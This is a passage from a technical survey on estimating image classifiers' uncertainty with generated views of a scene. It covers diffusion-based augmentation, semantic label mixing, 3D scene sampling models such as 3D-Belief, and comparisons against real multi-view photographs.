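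This leaves a limited range for estimating uncertainty. Below the threshold, the views keep the category but differ mainly in detail, so they may miss the changes that would confuse a classifier. Above it, the correct label may change, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

### Keeping the object while changing the picture

Newer methods add a second input to preserve the object. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* describes one from 2026. The method rotates, stretches or shifts the photograph, adds noise, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model that also receives a numerical description of the original photograph. The model can use this description at every step to restore what the noise has hidden.

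The main tests gave the network one labelled example of each of five categories it had not been trained on. The network compares its description of a new picture with its descriptions of the examples. In the table, one extra picture accompanies each example and each new picture, and the network averages the descriptions. The noise level runs from 0 to 1.

| Extra picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
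| none | 63.3 |
| rotated, warped or recoloured copy | 57.9 |
| generated, noise 0.2 | 63.5 |
| generated, noise 0.7 | 67.1 |
| generated, noise 1.0 | 67.0 |
| generated, noise 0.7, no description of the original | 53.9 |
| another real photograph of the same type of object | 78.0 |

At a noise level of 0.2, the views barely helped. At 0.7 they helped, but only if the model had the description of the original. Without the description, accuracy was lower than with no extra picture, which is consistent with high noise changing the picture's category.

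Accuracy was almost as good at the maximum noise level as at 0.7, even though hardly any of the original pixel information remains. The model evidently draws another object of the same type from the description alone. The paper advises against this setting because it risks losing the likeness to the original, especially for rare objects, but this problem barely shows in the accuracy figures. The best result in the table came from real photographs of other objects of the same type, so high accuracy doesn't show that a method produces views of one scene.

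Most of the gain also depended on adding generated pictures to the labelled examples. A simpler version of the classifier was 60.0% accurate without extra pictures. Adding one, two or three views of only the new picture gave 60.2%, 60.1% and 60.3%, all within the margin of error. Adding one view for both the new picture and the labelled examples gave 62.9%. An ordinary classifier has no labelled examples to add to when it is in use, so the results from varying only the new picture are closer to its situation. A test on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, was more encouraging. When the model was asked whether certain objects were in a photograph, combining its answers over the original and four generated views raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.1%.

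Some methods discard faulty views. *Diverse Data Augmentation with Diffusions for Effective Test-time Prompt Tuning* (2023) removes generated pictures whose description differs too much from that of the original, and those on which the classifier is not confident enough. The first filter is also reasonable for estimating uncertainty, as long as its threshold doesn't exclude real changes of view. The second would spoil the estimate, because it removes the views on which the classifier is uncertain.

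Guidance is another setting that exchanges variety for fidelity. Many diffusion models accept a label or a text, and guidance makes them follow it more closely. If ε(y) is the model's estimate of the noise given the label y, and ε(∅) its estimate without a label, the software uses

(1 + ω)ε(y) − ωε(∅)

where ω is the strength of the guidance. If the two estimates for one pixel are 0.6 and 0.5, then ω = 2 gives 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. This exaggerates the difference that the label makes. The pictures become more typical of the label, and they also become more alike.

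### Uncertainty from repeated draws

Few studies have used diffusion models to measure a separate classifier's uncertainty. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), one of the closest, uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. The method adds noise to a scan, has the model estimate the noise under each possible diagnosis, and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a set of votes, and a divided vote counts as uncertainty. Excluding the most uncertain cases raised accuracy, which is useful evidence about this type of classifier. However, the votes all concern one scan, and they don't show how a separate classifier would respond to another scan of the same patient.

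*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) measures how much generated pictures differ when only the starting noise changes. This variety in the generator's output may not match the variety in a classifier's labels, because the generator can produce very different pictures that all get the same label, or nearly identical ones that get different labels.

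### Pictures with a chosen degree of ambiguity

Generators have had clearer success at a related task, making ambiguous pictures on purpose. Ordinary training sets label every picture with complete certainty, which encourages classifiers to be overconfident. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, trained classifiers on additional pictures that mix two categories. Their method, semantic mixing, gives a diffusion model a mixed label such as 60% cat and 40% dog. Keeping the starting noise fixed and changing only the proportions produces a series in which a cat gradually turns into a dog in the same position. The older method, Mixup, overlays two photographs.

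The proportions given to the model are unreliable as labels, because the animal may look entirely like a cat at 60% and suddenly like a dog at 50%. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate them again from the finished picture. They take CLIP's numerical description of it and measure how far it lies along the line from the average dog to the average cat. If this position is p, with 0 for the average dog and 1 for the average cat, the share assigned to "cat" is

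1 / (1 + exp(−s(p − ½)))

With s = 4, a picture at p = 0.7 gets a share of 0.69, and one at the average cat gets 0.88. Tests on separate validation pictures gave s = 4 for two collections and s = 2.3 for another. With s = 2.3, a picture at the average cat would get a share of only 0.76. The labels are therefore adjustable estimates that work well for training, not independent measurements of how ambiguous a picture is.

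The effect on calibration was large. The table shows expected calibration error in percentage points for one type of network, ResNet-50.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Ordinary training and temperature scaling | Semantic mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.75 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.59 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.18 | 3.18 | 1.29 |
| ImageNet | 9.10 | – | 1.32 |

The new labels were essential. On CIFAR-100, the error was 10.84 with generated pictures of single categories, 5.20 with mixed pictures labelled by their original proportions, and 1.29 with mixed pictures and re-estimated labels. Overlaid photographs with the same training objective gave 2.49. The gain over the best competing method was much smaller on ImageNet, where that method had an error of 1.46.

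Semantic mixing improves a classifier's score for a single picture and needs no generator after training. But Luo and colleagues did not test whether the improved scores predict how the classifier's answers change between views of the same scene.

A generator can also be trained to produce pictures that are difficult for a particular classifier. In *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) trained a StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of them blurred or noisy, and gave it the classifier's top softmax score as an extra input. A user can then request an "8" that should score 0.7. Lowering the requested score while keeping the latent code fixed shows what makes that digit harder to classify, which in this study was mostly its shape, noise and blur. Requests for a score of 1 mostly produced images that scored close to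 1, but requests for 0.7 produced a wide range of scores.

A classifier may give an easy digit a low score because it is bad at recognising that digit, so a low score does not show that a picture is truly ambiguous. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) therefore generates pictures without using the classifier under test, and gives each picture a probability for every label. Using that classifier to generate the pictures would make the test circular and could favour some measures of uncertainty over others.

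Human answers are another outside reference. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards handwritten digits that one classifier is uncertain about or that two classifiers label differently, and shows them to people. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compares how people and classifiers label graded series of generated pictures. If 60% of people see a cat, that proportion is a label that doesn't depend on CLIP or the generator's settings.

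### When the generator decides the label

A generator can remove ambiguity as well as create it. Suppose a blurred photograph could show either a cat or a dog. If the generator turns it into 20 sharp pictures of cats, a good classifier will label all 20 as "cat". The scene entropy is then zero, but only because of label leakage, which means that the generated views contain a choice of label that the original picture does not support.

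In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) measured a strong bias toward whichever animal was more common in a GAN's training pictures. They reduced photographs of cats and dogs to a tiny fraction of their size, then restored them with PULSE, a program that searches a GAN for a sharp picture matching a blurred one. When 80% of the training pictures were dogs, PULSE restored 80% of the cats as dogs and only 2% of the dogs as cats. When 80% were cats, it restored 98% of the dogs as cats and 1% of the cats as dogs.

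They explain the tendency with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability of a dog is then

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

so a program that always draws the likelier animal draws a dog, even though the picture itself looks more like a cat. If no blurred picture favours cats by more than two to one, such a program never draws a cat.

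Drawing dogs and cats in the right proportions would give about 13 dogs and 7 cats in 20 views. If the classifier labels each of them correctly, the non-mode share is about one third and the entropy about 0.64 nats. A program that always draws the likelier animal gives zero for both, so the estimate misses the doubt about which scene is real. Neither measure uses the classifier's label for the original blurred picture. Comparing the views with that label would at least reveal cases where the classifier had called the picture "cat".

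A generator trained solely on cats, like the one in the Wellington experiment, can draw only cats. A text prompt or label similarly limits what a diffusion model draws. If a system passes the classifier's own answer to the generator as an instruction, the views will tend to confirm that answer, and strong guidance will make them do so more often. The medical study with the diffusion classifier uses this effect deliberately. It adds noise to a scan and reconstructs it under different diagnosis labels, so that doctors can see which regions change.

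The risk remains even when the generator isn't given the label. The 2026 method that worked at maximum noise used no pixel information from the photograph, yet it produced objects similar enough to improve accuracy, so the numerical description of the photograph must carry much of the information about the category. If that description places an ambiguous animal nearer to cats, the generator will probably produce cats. The risk is greatest when the network that produces the description and the classifier had similar training, because they may then make the same mistake. Pictures with known mixed labels would be a good test, since a generator that preserves ambiguity should turn an even mixture of cat and dog into cats about as often as dogs. None of these studies reports such a test.

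Jalal and colleagues propose posterior sampling, which draws each possible picture with its probability given the blurred one. In their tests, posterior sampling turned roughly as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, whatever the balance of the training set. But the proportions of cats and dogs it draws still depend on that balance. If cats and dogs are equally common where the camera is, the probability of a dog in the example is one third, but a generator trained on 80% dogs will draw dogs twice as often as it should.

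## Sampling several versions of what the camera did not see

Posterior sampling matters even more for surfaces missing from the picture, such as the back of a sofa, because they leave no traces in the pixels, while a blurred animal still leaves some. SHARP, which turns a photograph into Gaussians, makes only one guess for each hidden region. Other methods sample several scenes or pictures for the same photograph, each with a different guess about what is hidden.

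### Why a single answer is an average

Many reconstruction networks learn by reducing a squared error. Suppose a photograph shows the front of a closed cupboard. Among the training scenes that look like this, half of the cupboards are 20 cm deep and half are 60 cm deep. If the true depth is Z and the network answers a, the expected loss is

E[(Z − a)²] = Var(Z) + (E[Z] − a)²

The answer does not affect the variance, so the best choice is the mean, 40 cm, with an expected squared error of 400. Answering 20 or 60 would be right half of the time, but the squared error would average 800. Training therefore favours a depth that no cupboard has, and more training data would not change this. With absolute error, the best answer is the median, so if 60% of the cupboards are deep, the network always produces a deep one. In both cases, the label counts reflect no uncertainty about the cupboard's shape.

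In 2016, Fan, Su and Guibas gave such a network a random vector along with the photograph, so it could return different clouds of points for the same object. For each training photograph, the network made several clouds, and only the one closest to the true shape counted towards the loss. Two years later, Mandikal and colleagues first trained a network to compress whole shapes into codes, then predicted a range of codes from a photograph.

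Counting only the best guess rewards variety, but it can distort the proportions. Suppose 90% of the cupboards are deep, the network draws a deep one with probability q, and a miss costs 1. With n guesses the expected loss is

0.9(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.1qⁿ

because a training example costs something only if all n guesses miss. The best q is 0.90 for two guesses, 0.75 for three and 0.56 for ten. A network trained with ten guesses would therefore draw shallow cupboards more than four times as often as it should. That hardly matters to someone who wants to see the possibilities, but a Wellington posterior consists entirely of proportions.

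### What the random seed stands for

Diffusion models also train with squared error, yet their finished pictures are not averages, because they estimate the clean picture from a noisy version that already makes one possibility more likely. In the example of the evenly split cupboards, the true depth is either 20 or 60 cm. If adding noise with a standard deviation of 20 cm gives a reading of 50 cm, a depth of 60 is 2.7 times as likely as 20, and the best estimate is 49 cm, still a compromise. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 10 cm, the same reading makes 60 about 55 times as likely as 20, and the best estimate is 59 cm. As the model removes the noise step by step, chance differences at the start grow until the picture shows one of the two depths.

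A camera-conditioned diffusion model also receives the position and direction of the camera, so it can draw the scene from somewhere else. Van Hoorick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AnyView*, present such a model for video. They write its output as

new video ~ P(new video | original video, original camera, new camera)

where "~" means "is a random draw from". The randomness comes from the starting noise, which the software produces from a number called the seed. With the same inputs and no further randomness, the same seed gives the same result. No part of the seed corresponds to the depth of a cupboard or the colour of a wall. Together with the inputs, it settles everything that the inputs alone leave open, including details that the model is unsure of only because it learned them badly.

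AnyView receives six numbers for every pixel of both cameras. Three give the direction r of the ray of light that reaches the pixel, and three give the ray's moment, r × o, where o is the position of the camera. The moment distinguishes parallel rays from different positions, which have the same direction. Van Hoorick and colleagues didn't use a depth map to move pixels, because they wanted to keep errors in estimated depth out of the result. The model therefore had to learn from 12 collections of robot, driving, indoor and other scenes how near and far objects shift between views.

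This works much better on videos from collections that were part of AnyView's training. On test videos from those collections, its average LPIPS distance from the real second view was 0.441, compared with 0.602 for the best competing model, although some competitors had not trained on them. On material held out from training, the figures were 0.621 and 0.628.

Van Hoorick and colleagues also ran the model several times on the same input and mapped how much each pixel varied. In one example, the model fills a black bin that a robot's camera cannot see into with fruit, which is common in that training collection, and sometimes adds objects outside the original frame. In another, the objects stay recognizable but their positions shift between runs along the original line of sight, presumably because the model's depth estimates are uncertain. In a street scene filmed towards the front right,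 the buildings that the car passes look the same in every run, while the unseen left side varies.

These examples include no measurements, but they show that the samples vary roughly where they should. They also show how the training data limit that variation. If the bin holds tools, twenty samples of different fruit would misrepresent what it might contain, however much the pixels vary.

Pictures generated from the same seed may also show different scenes. If the software draws one view from the left and another from the right, the bin may be full in one and empty in the other. AnyView generates up to 41 frames of a video together, which makes them more likely to agree but does not guarantee that their geometry is consistent. Splitting the pooled entropy into variation within scenes and doubt about the scene requires several consistent views of each candidate scene, which twenty unrelated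 pictures do not provide.

### A scene with an observed and an imagined part

A model that samples whole three-dimensional scenes can supply them, since software can render any number of views from each sample. Yin, Wen and colleagues (May 2026) designed one such model, *3D-Belief*, for robots that move through unfamiliar buildings and have to guess what lies out of sight. It represents a scene with Gaussians, as SHARP does, but each Gaussian also carries a numerical description of its meaning, so a program can search the scene using a word such as "bed".

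The model divides the Gaussians into an observed part, which the pictures so far support, and an imagined part, which fills in the rest. The model works in four steps.

1. Build the observed part from the available picture.
2. Draw the imagined part, starting from random noise. Fresh noise gives another version of the room.
3. When the camera moves and takes a new picture, add what it shows to the observed part.
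4. Discard the whole imagined part and draw a new one.

In symbols, if z_t is the scene at time t and o_{t+1} the new picture, the model draws

z_{t+1} ~ p(z_{t+1} | o_{t+1}, observed part of z_t)

Suppose the original picture shows the foot of a bed, and one version of the room has a window behind it. If the next picture shows a bare wall there, keeping the window would contradict it. Discarding every version at each update avoids this and keeps the amount of computation per update constant, but it also discards versions that the new picture has made more likely.

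Bayes' rule would keep the candidates and change their weights. If two versions of the room are equally likely, and the new picture is four times as likely under version A, then A's probability rises from 50% to 80%. Yin and colleagues introduce their method with a formula that averages over the old candidates without changing their weights in this way:

b(s_{t+1}) = Σ P(s_{t+1} | o_{t+1}, s_t) b(s_t)

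Here b is the belief, the probability of each state s of the world. In the model, nothing in the room moves, so s_{t+1} equals s_t and the formula would leave the belief unchanged whatever the new picture showed. Drawing a new imagined part avoids this problem. But whether version A then appears in 80% of the draws depends on what the network has learned, because the procedure does not enforce it.

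Training requires only pairs of pictures of the same place with known camera positions. The software adds noise to one picture, called the target, and gives it to the network along with the clean one. The network must return a complete set of Gaussians, which a renderer draws from both camera positions. The loss measures how far the two renderings are from the real pictures. The network can therefore remove the noise from the flat target picture only by producing a scene that matches both views. The pairs came from simulated houses and from videos and scans of real places. Like the video clips that train motion models, each pair shows only one real example of what a hidden region contains.

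For regions the model had seen, Yin and colleagues compared its renderings with real pictures from the same position. On RealEstate10K, a collection of videos of homes, 3D-Belief's LPIPS distance from the real pictures was 0.066, compared with 0.098 for the best competitor, GEN3C. Unseen regions have no single right picture, so they used FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a real set (lower is better). GEN3C did slightly better on FID, with 24.3 against 26.5, but 3D-Belief was ahead on the equivalent measure for video, with 51.0 against 73.7. In simulated houses, 3D-Belief led on every measure. Both measures of unseen regions pool the pictures of many rooms, so a model could score well on them even if its draws for each room were nearly identical.

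The 3D-CORE benchmark tests the imagined scene itself, using simulated houses. It has 233 tasks in which the model completes a partly visible object, 263 in which it completes a room, and 474 in which the camera travels along a path and returns to its starting point. The competing method generates a video and then uses a separate network to reconstruct a scene from it.

| Task | Measure | 3D-Belief | Video, then reconstruction |
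|---|---|---|---|
| Object, 5% visible | target recognized in the imagined views | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Object, 55% visible | target recognized in the imagined views | 93.0% | 76.7% |
| Object, 55% visible | overlap with the true shape (0 to 1) | 0.318 | 0.243 |
| Room | free and occupied space correctly identified | 90.0% | 25.2% |
| Room | agreement on which objects are present (F1) | 0.536 | 0.531 |
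| Return to start | LPIPS between first and last view | 0.123 | 0.555 |

The large advantages are in layout and stability. Classification depends more on the objects in the room than on the free space between them, and the two methods are nearly equal on objects. The low recognition rate at 5% visibility is also a concern, because a label count is meaningful only if the object stays recognizable in every view.

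In the navigation tests, an agent using 3D-Belief searched simulated houses for a named object. At each step it sampled three versions of the surroundings, rendered the views along several possible paths, and followed the most promising path. It found the object in 59.2% of trials. Google's Gemini 3.0, which chose its moves from the images collected so far, succeeded in 45.0%, and an explorer that reconstructed only the observed parts succeeded in 27.5%. Gemini scored slightly higher, 41.5 to 40.2, on a measure that also rewards speed. With a real robot in a mock apartment, 3D-Belief succeeded in 55.6% of trials and Gemini in 23.1%. These rates match five successes in nine trials and three in thirteen, so they may be based on very few attempts.

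In the most relevant comparison, drawing one version instead of several lowered the success rate from 45.8% to 35.1%, which suggests that the alternatives contain useful information. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the same full model scored 59.2% in the main test and the paper does not explain the difference. Three draws are also too few for a Wellington posterior. If a possibility has a probability of 10%, three independent draws miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). Yin and colleagues did not test whether possibilities appear among the draws as often as they occur in real rooms.

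### What a prior adds to the photographs

An older way to model a scene is to fit a radiance field to several photographs of it. A radiance field gives a colour and an opacity for every point in space. To predict a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours of the points along it:

C = T₁a₁c₁ + T₂a₂c₂ + …, where T_i = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_{i−1})

Here c_i is the colour of the i-th point, a_i is its opacity from 0 to 1, and T_i is the share of light that gets through the points in front of it. Fitting adjusts the colours and opacities until the predicted pixels match the photographs.

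If a ray hits an opaque door, a is 1 at the door and T is 0 for every point behind it. The cupboard's contents could be red, blue or missing without changing the predicted pixel, so the photographs do not constrain them. What the fitted field contains behind the door comes from its starting values or from a general bias toward smoothness. Repeating the fit from different starting values may reveal which regions are unconstrained, but the variation between fits would not show what cupboards usually contain. With a single photograph, depth is almost entirely unconstrained too.

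A model trained on many scenes adds this missing knowledge as a prior. *Matisse* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this prior can help. It reports the Chamfer distance, roughly the average gap between the predicted surface and the true one, for household objects on a table. Four systems that fitted Gaussians to five photographs had errors of 12.3 to 18.5 mm, while SAM3D, a generative model that completes whole objects, had an error of 7.0 mm from one photograph. The benefit was less clear for single scanned objects, where the error was 79.5 mm for SAM3D and 72.1 to 100.9 mm for the fitted Gaussians.

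More photographs may not close the gap. On the table scenes, one fitting method still had a higher error with up to 50 photographs than Matisse had with five. Yu and colleagues attribute this to surfaces that no camera position can reveal, such as the underside of an object resting on the table.

Matisse also turns a completed shape into a measure of uncertainty, and it does so without drawing several completions. SAM3D divides the space around an object into a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and keeps a numerical description, called a token, for each of the 4,096 positions. When the generator combines several photographs, it assigns each photograph a weight that reflects how strongly it supports each token. Yu and colleagues treat the weight as a measure of precision. Before any photograph, a token has the variance σ²/α, where α is a constant. A photograph with weight M counts as a measurement with variance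 σ²/M. When independent measurements are combined, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, so the remaining share of the original variance is

U = α / (α + E)

where E is the sum of the weights. With α = 1, as in their experiments, a token without any support has an uncertainty of 1, and one that three photographs support with a weight of 1 each has an uncertainty of 0.25. The system then chooses the next camera position from which the most uncertainty is visible, with a bonus for positions far from earlier ones.

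This takes little computation, but it measures support rather than the range of possible shapes. An unsupported token gets an uncertainty of 1 whether it belongs to the far side of a ball, which is easy to guess, or to something unpredictable. On nearly 900,000 surface points from 30 objects, the rank correlation between U and the actual error was 0.266, where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated. U was still useful for choosing photographs. The Chamfer distance for single objects was 12.7% lower than with random camera positions, the best alternative. Matisse could help choose where to take another photograph to estimate a classifier's uncertainty, but its score doesn't provide alternative pictures for the classifier to label.

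### When imagined views feed a decision

Researchers have mostly used generated views to help a system answer questions or navigate. Their tests measure correct answers and successful searches, not how well the views estimate a classifier's uncertainty. The results still help show when generated views can be trusted.

An early example is Generative World Explorer, which Lu, Shu and colleagues (2024) describe in *GenEx*. Given a panorama, a model that handles images and text chooses a direction and a distance. A video generator then shows what moving that way might look like, and the first model uses the video to revise its belief about the surroundings before it acts. In their example, a taxi stops at a green light for no visible reason. The driver behind it imagines the view from the taxi, considers that an ambulance may be approaching, and clears the road.

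Lu and colleagues write the revision as a product of the old belief and the probabilities of the imagined views, in the place where the usual rule has real observations. They expect a longer imagined walk to bring the belief closer to what the agent would believe if it could see everything. Probability theory does not support this in general. For any state s and possible observations o,

Σ P(o) P(s | o) = P(s)

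so if an agent imagines observations as often as it expects them and updates on each, its average belief stays where it was. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance of an ambulance, and the generator shows one in 20% of its draws. An agent that treats one draw as real becomes certain of an ambulance in a fifth of cases and certain that there is none in the rest. Averaging over many draws returns the original 20%. Imagination can help only if the generator contributes knowledge that the agent lacked or could not use, for example about how a scene changes when the camera turns.

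Three studies tested whether generators contribute such knowledge to vision-language models that answer questions about space. In *When and How Much to Imagine*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used questions from SAT-Real, such as what a person would face after turning left. In *Thinking with Novel Views*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 695 questions about orientation, position, size and the relations between objects from two existing benchmarks. In *Representing the Unseen*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 922 questions about scanned buildings, where the true view from the new position was available for comparison. Yin and colleagues also tried 3D-Belief on SAT-Real.

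| Questions | Answering model | Original pictures only (%) | With generated views (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Real, always imagining | GPT-4.1 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| SAT-Real, views from 3D-Belief | Gemini 3.0 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| 695 questions, weakest generator | GPT-5 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 695 questions, best generator | GPT-5 | 70.4 | 72.9 |
| Buildings, view after a movement | GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.2 | 54.7 |
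| Buildings, combining several views | GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0 | 76.0 |

Average accuracy does not show how many answers imagined views correct and how many they spoil. In a diagnostic test on SAT-Real, published in February, accuracy was 62.0% without imagined views and 66.6% when the system always used them. It would have been 75.3% if the system had used them only where they led to the right answer. Imagined views therefore corrected 13.3% of the answers and spoiled 8.7%. The study also classes views as misleading when the model would have been wrong without them and is still wrong after imagining. Always using imagined views took about 30 times as long.

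With GPT-4.1, one imagined view raised accuracy from 74% to 76% and a second raised it to 80%, but further views brought no gain and eventually lowered it. Letting the model decide whether to generate views, and along which path, gave 79.3% accuracy with an average of 0.73 generator calls per question, compared with 77.3% and 12.34 calls for the exhaustive method. In a navigation test, this selective approach raised the success rate only from 36.0% to 37.5%.

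Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the generator. In the May study by Zhang and colleagues, a model first chooses a camera movement, given as three distances and three angles. A generator then draws the new view, and the model answers from both pictures. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 points across four answering models. With GPT-5 answering, accuracy ranged from 68.6% to 72.9% depending on the generator. When GPT-Image-1 drew the views, 60.8% of the remaining errors came from faulty pictures, 24.9% from badly chosen camera movements, and 14.3% from misreading a correct view.

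With Gemini 3 Flash and the best generator, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.6% when the model could reject a view and ask for another, then fell to 79.3% with a second round of checking. The check cut errors from badly chosen movements from 81 to 24, but errors from faulty pictures rose from 85 to 101. Asking for a better camera position does not make the generator draw the view more faithfully. Selecting the most helpful view also makes sense only when the aim is one good answer. For a Wellington posterior, it would change the proportions that the label count is supposed to measure.

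The October study measures the value of a new view separately from the generator's errors. On questions about the view after a movement, the true picture from the new position raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 57.2% to 66.1%, while the generated one lowered it to 54.7%. Wrong guesses about hidden objects only partly explain the drop. The software also had to work out the new position from a written instruction, and half of the time it was off by more than 1.4 m. On questions that required combining two or three overlapping pictures, accuracy was about the same with the generated view (76.0%) as with the true one (75.7%). Those pictures showed more of the scene, and the software did not have to follow a written route.

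Even an accurate view can make a model's answers worse. When Zhao and colleagues added the real picture from the new position, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 58.2% on questions about which object would be farthest away after the movement. A changed answer therefore does not prove that the generator is bad. Likewise, a generated view may reveal a real weakness in a classifier or create a false one, and the only way to tell is to test the classifier on a real picture from the same position.

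These errors would affect a label count differently from question answering. A misplaced camera does less damage when the views are meant to cover a range of positions anyway. One strange picture among 20 changes the non-mode share by at most 0.05, but it may completely mislead a question-answering model that receives only that picture. A generator that always fills the bin with fruit could lead to correct answers to many questions and still give the wrong label proportions every time.

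Zhao and colleagues also built GEARS, a method that comes close to testing stability. It compares the model's answer from the original picture with its answer after receiving a generated view. It keeps the answer if the two agree, and otherwise chooses among the original picture and other descriptions of the generated scene, such as a depth map or a plan from above. This raised accuracy on the movement questions from 57.2% with the original picture alone to 61.4%. But GEARS generates only one scene per question, so it cannot show how the answer would vary between different guesses about what the camera did not see.

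## Testing the estimates against real photographs of the same scene

Testing whether generated views produce the right mix of labels requires many real photographs of the same scene. Correct answers to questions about a room do not show this. The classifier labels every photograph, and these labels are the empirical reference for an estimate made from only one of them. Tsuei and colleagues, who call the reference the "empirical paragon", ran this comparison in the study that introduced the Wellington posterior. No one appears to have repeated it since.

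### How the classifiers labelled real pictures

Tsuei and colleagues used 500 test videos from Objectron, covering nine kinds of object, such as shoes, chairs and cereal boxes. They took 20 evenly spaced frames from each video as the reference and used the middle frame as the anchor image. They also used 889 scenes in 30 categories from ImageNetVid-Robust, one of the two collections that Shankar and colleagues assembled. Each of these scenes has an anchor and 20 frames from just before and after it.

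Tsuei and colleagues suspected that video frames show a narrow range of views, so they also made two small image sets with two objects from each Objectron category. MiniObjectron has 20 real photographs taken from positions around each object. SyntheticObjectron has 468 computer-generated pictures of each object from exactly known positions.

The classifiers were ResNet-50 for the three Objectron sets and ResNet-101 for ImageNetVid-Robust. Both are common convolutional networks. The researchers took versions pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on one frame from each training video. They did this three times, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the results.

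| Set | Scenes | Pictures per scene | Mean non-mode share | Mean scene entropy, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectron | 500 | 20 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| ImageNetVid-Robust | 889 | 20 | 0.093 | 0.213 |
| MiniObjectron | 18 | 20 | 0.227 | 0.269 |
| SyntheticObjectron | 18 | 468 | 0.291 | 0.340 |

The classifier gave most scenes in the two large sets the same label in nearly every frame, but its labels varied a lot for a minority of scenes. Average accuracy does not show this variation. On ImageNetVid-Robust, the classifier was right on 72.1% of anchors and 71.9% of all frames, although it gave about one frame in eleven a label other than the most common one for its scene.

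The same figures show a limit to what even a perfect Wellington posterior could achieve. The ImageNetVid classifier mislabelled 28.1% of the frames, but only 9.3% of frames had a label other than the most common one for their scene. So at least 18.8% of frames, or two thirds of all the errors, had a wrong label that was also their scene's most common label. Counting how often labels disagree within a scene does not single out these errors. On Objectron, where the classifier mislabelled 3.9% of frames, the same calculation shows that at least a fifth of the errors were of this kind.

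The entropies in the bottom two rows cannot be in nats. Let q be the non-mode share, the fraction of a scene's views that do not get the most common label. For a given q up to one half, entropy is lowest when all of those views get the same label, and it then equals −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This curve lies on or above the straight line from 0 at q = 0 to ln 2 at q = ½, so the entropy is at least 2 ln 2, or 1.39, times q. The bound also holds for larger shares and for averages over scenes. In nats, MiniObjectron's entropy should therefore be at least 0.315 and SyntheticObjectron's at least 0.403, but the reported values are 0.269 and 0.340.

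The likely cause is that Tsuei and colleagues divided the small sets' entropies by the maximum, ln 9, and left the other two in nats. Their histograms support this. The histogram means for Objectron (0.03) and ImageNetVid-Robust (0.06) are close to the table's values divided by ln 9 and ln 30, respectively. For the small sets, the histogram and table values roughly agree without any conversion. In nats, the small sets' entropies are about 0.59 and 0.75. The other two measures have similar problems. For example, Objectron's mean logit spread is 1.58 in the table and 18.38 in the histogram. The non-mode share is the safest measure for comparing the four sets because it does not depend on units.

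### Disturbing the network instead of the picture

Three of the five methods compared vary the network's weights instead of generating pictures, and count how often the anchor image's label changes. Tsuei and colleagues justify this by arguing that any change to a picture is equivalent to a change in the first layer's weights.

Suppose a layer has a single output with weights (2, 1), and a picture has two pixels with values (3, 4). The output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Brightening the first pixel to 4 raises it to 12. Leaving the picture alone and changing the weights to (2.24, 1.32) also gives 12. In general, if W is the matrix of weights, x the picture and Δx the change to it, the required change in the weights is

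ΔW = W·Δx·xᵀ / ‖x‖²

because multiplying this by x gives W·Δx.

The equivalence holds for one picture at a time. For a picture with values (0, 5), brightening the first pixel by 1 adds 2 to the output, but the new weights add only 1.6. The equivalence also requires a separate weight for every pixel, whereas the first layer of a ResNet applies the same 9,408 weights at every position, far too few to reproduce an arbitrary change to 150,528 pixel values. Tsuei and colleagues point out that changes in deeper layers can express more complicated disturbances. Even so, the argument shows only that suitable weights may exist, not that random variation in training would produce them as often as a moving camera produces the corresponding pictures.

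The weight methods are still a useful comparison because they need no model of the scene. If generated views predict the reference no better than the weight methods do, reconstructing the scene has added little. Tsuei and colleagues set up the weight methods as follows.

- **Dropout:** They trained a separate network in which 5% of the internal values were set to zero at random, left this switched on, and ran each anchor 20 times.
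- **Deep ensemble:** They trained 20 networks, each without a random 5% of the training data, and collected one label from each.
- **Linearised fine-tuning:** They trained 20 linear approximations of the network and used the variance of each weight to calculate the spread of the logits.

The last method took about three hours on one graphics processor for the ImageNetVid-Robust anchors, after 11 hours of training. Each attempt to adjust the assumed variances would have taken another three hours, so the researchers used the variances from the 20 networks without tuning.

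The two methods that generate pictures, test-time augmentation and depth-based reprojection, each used 20 views per anchor. Depth-based reprojection has results only for Objectron, where Tsuei and colleagues gave it measured distances that the other methods did not receive.

### How close the estimates came

Tsuei and colleagues judged each method by its mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and measured uncertainty of a scene, and by the correlation between the two. Suppose three scenes have measured entropies of 0, 0 and 0.6, and a method estimates 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The gaps are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the mean absolute error is 0.2. The correlation is 0.5. Estimating zero for every scene would also give an error of 0.2.

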